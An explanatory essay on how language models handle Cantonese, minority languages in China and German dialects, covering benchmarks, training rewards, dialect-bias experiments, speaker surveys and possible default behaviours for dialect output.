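About 85 million people speak Cantonese, but they mostly write in standard Chinese. Hong Kong's newspapers and official letters use it, and people read it aloud with Cantonese pronunciation. Many consider written Cantonese informal or even vulgar, so it is largely confined to messages, social media and fiction. *CantoNLU* (2025) found that a small model trained on Mandarin, with no Cantonese training, averaged 68.1 on tests of Cantonese comprehension, while the best model with Cantonese training scored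 69.4.

Local knowledge is a bigger problem. Pei and colleagues wrote 294 questions about facts that appear on Cantonese Wikipedia pages but not in the introductions to the matching Mandarin pages. Cantonese Wikipedia has 146,000 pages, compared with 1.5 million in Mandarin. Llama and OpenAI's open models, from the US, and Qwen, from China, all did badly. They did much better when given the Cantonese introduction to read, and better still with a Mandarin translation of it.

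*HKCanto-Eval* (2025) tests comprehension, knowledge of Hong Kong and knowledge of the Cantonese language. Its developers found that commercial models generally beat open ones but still had significant gaps in anything specific to Cantonese. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark in September to compare two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with Cantonese versions they had built from those models. All figures are percentages.

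| Model | Exams, English | Exams, Cantonese | Hong Kong culture | Cantonese language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 86.7 | 82.5 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| CantoneseLLM v2 30B | 84.3 | 76.2 | 65.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1 | 76.7 | 57.9 | 39.5 |
| CantoneseLLM v2 8B | 73.9 | 69.7 | 58.3 | 36.0 |

Qwen already answered exam questions in Cantonese nearly as well as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) cites an earlier difference of about 20 percent, so the gap may have narrowed, though the tests differ. The versions of Qwen with extra Cantonese training scored lower in nearly every column. The training gave them a Cantonese voice, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

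### How Hong Kong's developers make a model write Cantonese

Cheng and colleagues collected 784 million tokens of text about Hong Kong or in Cantonese, with some English mixed in. Thirteen years of Common Crawl yielded only 477,298 different Cantonese documents, of which the researchers kept 31,505 after quality checks. These supplied 5.4 percent of the tokens. Web fiction supplied another 17 percent and was the only source with long stretches of continuous Cantonese.

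This training gave the models local knowledge, but they still tended to reason in standard written Chinese or in simplified characters, which Hong Kong doesn't normally use. The developers finally changed this by making language part of the reward:

reward = language × format × (½ × correctness + ½ × presentation)

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The language score is 1 for Cantonese but only 0.1 for standard written Chinese, with a further penalty for simplified characters. A correct, well-presented answer in standard written Chinese therefore earns at most 0.1, while a wrong answer in good Cantonese can earn 0.5. If the developers had merely added a few points for Cantonese, a more reliable answer in standard written Chinese could have made up for losing them. Multiplying by the language score makes the loss larger than the likely gain.

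Both sizes of the model ended up reasoning and answering in Cantonese. Partway through training, the larger one overused Cantonese, including in 87 percent of its attempts at maths problems that asked for standard written Chinese. AMÁLIA had similar difficulty switching out of European Portuguese.

Hong Kong has room for this work because Cantonese is its usual spoken language in government and business, and mainland China's common-language law doesn't apply there. One company, Votee AI, retrains models from Meta and Alibaba on Cantonese and sells them to banks, universities and government departments. Gordon (2026) reports in *Hong Kong’s Votee AI is taking on English and Mandarin’s AI dominance* that its chief executive, Pak-Sun Ting, argues AI is "essentially useless" unless it covers the Cantonese used in schools, health care and police work. Ting also doesn't want the city to depend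 on anyone who could switch its AI off. Votee gets text from the public broadcaster, universities and the web, and generates more itself. Training costs roughly 250,000 dollars, which a city or a large company can afford.

Votee also paid for some of the data behind CantoneseLLM v2, while Google and universities in Japan supplied much of the computing power. The city government funds a separate centre, led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which in 2025 introduced a DeepSeek-based model that works in Cantonese, Putonghua and English. In *How Well Do LLMs Handle Cantonese?*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), from two other local universities, had argued for better models on economic grounds, citing the importance of the region that joins Hong Kong and Macau to neighbouring Guangdong.

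### A common language or assimilation

Beijing argues that a common language opens up work and public services. More than 80 percent of the population can now communicate in Putonghua, and people who don't speak it have few options outside their home region. The ethnic-unity law supports language classes for people who move to find work. Xinhua's *China adopts law to promote ethnic unity and development* (2026) presents the law as a foundation for "common prosperity" among the country's 56 ethnic groups. In China Daily's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026), Zhu Yafeng of Xinjiang University says the law protects each group's cultural roots and promotes a shared language.

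The government also has a political aim. NPC Observer's *China Amends Common Language Law to Expand Mandarin Use* explains that Xi Jinping has argued a common language is the key to making all ethnic groups identify with the nation, its culture and the Communist Party. Job prospects alone would justify teaching Putonghua well, but they don't explain why Chinese must be more prominent than Uyghur on signs in both languages.

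Critics see the laws as a programme of assimilation. The International Campaign for Tibet (2026), an advocacy group, argues that the ethnic-unity law legitimises policies that force Tibetans to assimilate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) calls the law a decisive turn away from ethnic autonomy. Chinese Human Rights Defenders warn that it could be used against parents who teach their children their own language or religion. The clause on parents forbids teaching children ideas harmful to ethnic unity but doesn't mention language, so that risk depends on how officials interpret the clause.

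The government can point to the law's promise to safeguard minority languages. But Melbourne Asia Review's *China's official common language gains further strength against minority languages* describes a conflict between the freedom to use these languages and the constitutional duty to promote the common language, and finds that current policy puts the common language first. Critics object mainly because China's schools, like France's before them, are moving towards teaching the national language in place of minority languages.

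### Do models speed up the loss of a language?

The legal texts, the shortage of training text and the test scores are well documented, but the claim that language models make people give up Tibetan or Uyghur is only an inference. Wang and colleagues suggest that pupils who study with AI may come to favour the languages it handles well and neglect their own. That is plausible, especially for homework, where Qwen would be far more helpful in Chinese than in Tibetan. But their study tested models rather than pupils, and none of the other studies tracked what speakers did either.

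The claim that the laws cause the low scores is also an inference. American models did just as badly in the small-model comparison, though Chinese law did not require their developers to put Mandarin first. Scarce text and little commercial demand would be enough to explain the result. The state could still do much more about both, as Norway's work on Sámi shows. It funds schools, publishers and broadcasters, so it has a lot of influence over how much Tibetan text exists.

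The effect of models will be hard to separate from that of schools. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Inner Mongolia began switching several school subjects from Mongolian to Chinese, and parents protested. If young Mongolians write less Mongolian ten years from now, the schools will be the more obvious cause. To find out whether chatbots add to the decline, researchers would have to compare similar pupils with and without access to a model that works well in Mongolian. No Chinese company offers such a model yet.

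## German dialects: how models judge their speakers and what the speakers want

The tests in Tibetan and Uyghur examined only models. Researchers studying German dialects have tested what models assume about dialect speakers and have also asked the speakers what they want from the technology.

More than 40 percent of people in Germany speak a regional dialect, and most of them also know Standard German. "I don't know" is *Ich weiß nicht* in Standard German and *I woaß ned* in Munich. Speaking dialect can put a person at a disadvantage in Germany, unlike in Switzerland. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which dialect speakers earned less than other people and did worse in hiring, then tests whether language models reproduce the stereotypes behind these disadvantages.

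### Naming a dialect and showing it

Each prompt describes two people, Writer A and Writer B, one of whom uses dialect. Some prompts name the dialect, stating that A "writes in standard German" and B "writes in Alemannic German dialect". Others don't mention dialect and instead show a passage by each writer, with the same content in both.

The passages came from 350 Wikipedia articles, fifty in each of seven varieties: Bavarian, Alemannic, Rhine Franconian, Ripuarian (spoken around Cologne), Low German, North Frisian and Saterland Frisian. GPT-4o translated them into Standard German, and a native speaker corrected the results. Germany officially recognises Low German and the two Frisian varieties as languages, so "dialect" is a loose label for the group.

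In an association task, the model assigns ten adjectives, such as "illiterate" and "scholarly", to the two writers. Five of them fit a stereotype of dialect speakers and five fit its opposite. The score is

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

Suppose the dialect writer gets four "uneducated" adjectives and one "educated" one, and the standard writer gets the rest. The bias score is then 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and 0 means it showed no pattern.

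In a decision task, the model writes a short profile of each person and then makes a recommendation. At a career fair, for instance, one stall is hiring psychiatrists and the other is hiring farmworkers. A stereotypical choice scores +1 and the opposite scores −1, so an average of 0.5 means that 75 of 100 choices were stereotypical.

Bui and colleagues tested ten models on six traits that Germans associate with dialect speakers: uneducated, careless, closed-minded, rural, hot-tempered and friendly. In the adjective task, 113 of 120 scores differed significantly from zero, as did 117 of 120 in the decision task. Most effect sizes were moderate to large. Given dialect text, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" in the adjective task and 0.91 in the decision task, which means it assigned the dialect writer the job associated with less education about 19 times out of 20.

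Friendliness is the only flattering trait on the list. Germans rate Bavarian and Saxon as friendlier than standard German, but in the association task most of the models' significant scores linked the dialect writer with "unfriendly". In the decision task, the models' choices matched the public's view that dialect speakers are friendlier.

The models might have been reacting only to odd spelling. To check, the researchers garbled the standard passages, changing each word with a probability of one half, and compared them with the clean versions. Dialect text produced more bias than garbled text on every trait except friendliness. The differences between the seven varieties were small.

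Naming the dialect generally produced more bias than showing it. In the association task, 44 of 60 comparisons between the two methods differed significantly, and naming produced more bias in 70 percent of those. In the decision task, 52 of 60 differed significantly, and naming produced more bias in 88 percent of those.

Hofmann and colleagues found the reverse for African American English (AAE). Models described African Americans favorably when a prompt named them, but described people unfavorably when given their tweets in the dialect. Part of the explanation may be that Hofmann's prompts named a race, while those of Bui and colleagues named a dialect. Companies have worked hard to stop models from disparaging African Americans, and probably nobody has done the same for Bavarians.

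The other likely reason is that Bui and colleagues' German experiment always presented two writers together, and labels increase bias more in that arrangement. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested labels on AAE tweets with three models. When the models rated one tweet at a time, naming the dialect made little consistent difference, and two of the three became slightly less biased. When they saw an AAE tweet beside its standard version, the label increased the bias of two of them.

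Its scores also exaggerate the strength of a model's preferences. Both tasks force a choice, so a model with a slight but consistent preference scores close to 1. When the prompt gives only the speaker's dialect, the model has to base its choice on that. Dialects are also more common in the countryside, which partly explains recommending a house among open fields to a dialect speaker, though sending her to the farmworkers' stall is harder to excuse.

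These results matter more for software that ranks people than for casual conversation. Germans write job applications in Standard German, so an employer's model will rarely process dialect text. But an application might well mention dialect, for example if the applicant lists her village's dialect theatre as a hobby.

### What 327 speakers considered useful

In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) asked speakers of German dialects and Low German to rate possible tools for their own variety. The online questionnaire ran for three weeks in autumn 2023, and 327 speakers completed it. About 72 percent spoke a dialect from Germany, 14 percent one from Switzerland and 6 percent one from Austria.

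| Tool | Respondents who considered it useful |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71% |
| Dictation from spoken dialect into Standard German text | 61% |
| Dictation from spoken dialect into dialect text | 58% |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52% |
| Translation from dialect into Standard German | 52% |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48% |
| Software that reads dialect text aloud | 47% |
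| Search engine that accepts dialect | 43% |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34% |
| Spelling or grammar checker for dialect | 25% |

Dialect speakers mostly wanted to be understood in dialect, preferably when speaking, and were less keen on dialect output. If only a third of them see a use for a chatbot that answers in dialect, it is hard to argue that answering them in standard German is a harm in itself.

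Bourdieu might reply that people who have always needed standard German for anything important have learned not to ask for more. But more than a third of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect, for instance as teachers or members of societies, and these people are the least likely to have accepted its low status. They rated written dialect output higher than the others did, though the ranking of the tools barely changed when Blaschke and colleagues excluded this group.

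Some of the reluctance came from worry that a machine would get the dialect wrong. Several respondents opposed spellcheckers because these would push their writing towards an arbitrary standard version of the dialect. Two thirds wrote their dialect at least occasionally, mostly in text messages, and nearly as many opposed a standard spelling for it. People who spell by ear to make their messages sound like their own village have good reason to distrust a model that has to use one spelling. A model that wrote the dialect well might have been more popular, but respondents had none to try.

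The respondents also differed in what they wanted. Speakers of Low German, which has several proposed spelling systems, were more interested than other Germans and Austrians in chatbots that answer in it. Of the Swiss respondents, 87 percent wanted voice assistants that understand dialect.

Blaschke and colleagues recruited through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, so the percentages don't represent all speakers. They asked whether a tool would be useful, but didn't ask whether people would use it or what a chatbot should do by default. The gap between dialect input and dialect output is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because the same people showed it in their answers about both assistants and chatbots.

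### South Tyrol and the proposal to publish dialect gaps

A law protecting a minority's language can protect a standard that the minority doesn't use at home. In South Tyrol, about 300,000 people speak and text in German dialects, and German has equal legal status with Italian, but schools and official documents use Standard German. Platzgummer and colleagues report that people speak Standard German mainly at school and with German tourists, and find it somewhat foreign.

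Verena Platzgummer, who speaks the South Tyrolean dialect of German, asked several chatbots *Versteasch du mi?* ("Do you understand me?"), and they answered yes. Nobody can say how well they understand it, because catalogues of language data have no code for South Tyrolean and file it under Bavarian. Bavarian has about 15 million speakers, but its largest resource in OPUS, a public collection of translated texts, contains only 156,237 words.

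Platzgummer and colleagues propose that developers measure and publish the dialect gap, and that governments require or reward this. The proposal is good, since companies tend to improve what they have to report. But the paper describes the gap as the loss in performance compared with English. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly in English, 85 percent in Standard German and 75 percent in South Tyrolean. South Tyrolean is 15 points below English, but 5 of those points also affect people who speak only Standard German. The part due to dialect is the 10-point difference between South Tyrolean and Standard German.

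A published gap would also need a separate figure for each dialect, because a decent score for Munich could otherwise hide a poor one for Bolzano. It would normally cover only the accuracy of answers, so a model could have almost no gap and still match dialect speakers with farm work.

Platzgummer and colleagues expect most South Tyroleans to use Standard German with chatbots, since they consider themselves proficient in it. The researchers think this poses little threat to the dialect at present. The most advanced local project matches the survey's priorities. It adapted OpenAI's speech recognition program to turn spoken dialect into Standard German subtitles, and cut the word error rate from 56 to 12 percent.

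### When a machine writes in the user's dialect

The best experimental evidence on how people react to a model that writes dialect comes from the United States. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 Black Americans who used African American English (AAE). Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated assistant offered help in standard English for one video and in AAE for the other. Participants could accept its suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

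The roughly 400 participants who recognised that one assistant was using AAE accepted help from the standard English assistant only slightly more often, by 0.12 standard deviations. They also trusted it more (0.19), were more satisfied with it (0.20) and found it less frustrating (0.21). When asked to choose between the assistants, they more clearly preferred the standard one (0.44).

Some participants enjoyed the AAE assistant, and one said its answers felt "more like me talking". Others found it fake or mocking. One participant disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, especially if its programmer wasn't Black. A parallel group of 487 people who used queer slang had no clear preference between an assistant that used the slang and one that used standard English, so the reaction depends on the variety and its history.

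The experiment didn't test mirroring, however, because the questions were in standard English and the assistant then switched to AAE. The assistant also offered only single, prewritten suggestions, which GPT-4 had translated into AAE. People may react differently in a longer conversation that they start in AAE.

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) found a more favourable response. In the study, 228 Black Americans judged passages in which a model continued someone's interview or tweet. They considered the models' AAE at least as authentic as the transcribed speech of real people and, on average, did not find it offensive, but they leaned slightly towards calling Llama's continuations of tweets mocking. The models had real examples to imitate, which probably helped. They were also writing as a Black speaker, whereas Basoah and colleagues' assistant was addressing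 one, and people may accept help with their own voice more readily than a chatbot that adopts it.

*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks of both imitating a dialect and refusing to. Imitation can serve speakers in their own variety, but it can also produce a caricature. The paper cites a study in which native speakers found ChatGPT's imitations of their varieties more demeaning than its answers to standard English. Imitation also helps outsiders pose as members of a community, as Russian accounts did when they pretended to be Black Americans, and it could help someone infiltrate and monitor it. But a model that refuses to write anything except the standard excludes people who want to use their own variety.

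Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is correct, and that it matters more who has the authority to decide. They also warn that national models can reduce the dominance of English while creating a new hierarchy within the country, and recommend that model builders publish which varieties they chose to support and why. Publishing this would help, but someone still has to set a default, and the evidence favours some choices over others.

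### Four possible defaults

A model could always write the standard language. The American experiment and the German survey both give some support to this default, and it avoids bad dialect. When *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) asked models for a Bavarian sentence, EuroLLM-9B was the only free model that wrote natural dialect. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also did, but Google's Gemma 2 wrote something that only looked Bavarian. A third of the German respondents saw a use for dialect answers, though, so the model should still write dialect on request. Always writing the standard also doesn't help a user whose question the model misunderstands.

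A model could mirror the user's dialect. Norway's rule for official letters works this way, but it covers two standards that have dictionaries and trained writers. Many dialects are far beyond what models can write. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (Bui, Mager and colleagues, 2026) tests models on words from a 1966 dictionary of the Mainz dialect. Given a definition, the best open model produced the right word 1.51 percent of the time. Old dictionary words without context are a harsh test, but a model that can't produce *Schimmes* ("hunger") is unlikely to hold a convincing conversation in the dialect.

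Mirroring a user's dialect can also go too far. *Finding A Voice* (2025) found that people rated chatbots that used heavy AAE worse than those that used a lighter version, especially for offensiveness. Kou and colleagues' first attempt to make a model match its users' Singlish also overdid it. And someone who writes a sentence in Bavarian may not want a reply in Bavarian. The German survey suggests that most people who use dialect with a chatbot mainly want it to understand them.

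A model could ask users once which variety they want and remember the answer. Sandoval and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they asked 104 Black Americans what a model should do in seven situations. The most popular answers were to use standard English or to let the user switch. Automatic detection was more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere, and people preferred standard English for email. These results support giving users control, but a single remembered answer would be wrong for somebody who texts in dialect and writes to her landlord in the standard, so the model would have to remember a choice for each kind of writing.

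If a service stores a user's choice of dialect and adds "this user speaks Bavarian" to every prompt, it also gives the model the sort of label that increased bias in the German experiment. The tests on single AAE tweets suggest that the risk is small in ordinary conversation, but a service has no reason to include the setting when a model is comparing people.

A model that understands every variety but writes only one fits the German survey best, because most respondents wanted dialect to be understood and many distrusted dialect output. The South Tyrolean subtitles show that a modest project can greatly improve understanding of speech. Understanding of text needs much more work. On the Mainz test, the best model explained only 6.27 percent of the dialect words correctly, while the same models averaged 87 percent on English words.

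Answering only in Standard German would also leave dialects without new uses in writing. Just over half of the survey's respondents thought that more technology would make their dialect more attractive to young people, and 31 percent said they would use their dialect more themselves. A model that accepts Low German but always answers in Standard German would do little to bring about either change. This approach also works only for people who can read the standard language comfortably, as German dialect speakers usually can but some speakers of Arabic dialects cannot.

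For German, the most defensible default is a model that understands as many dialects as possible, answers in Standard German, and lets users switch to any dialect it writes well, as judged by that dialect's speakers. Developers should offer the switch to Low German speakers first, since they showed more interest in dialect answers. No one has yet tested this default with people who start a conversation in dialect, and a trial could change the conclusion about whether the model should reply in the user's dialect without being asked.

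Understanding dialect better won't by itself make models fairer. In the decision task with dialect text, the larger model in a family was more biased than the smaller one in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Bui and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more of the stereotypes along with other knowledge. A developer who teaches a model Bavarian should therefore repeat the career-fair test afterwards.
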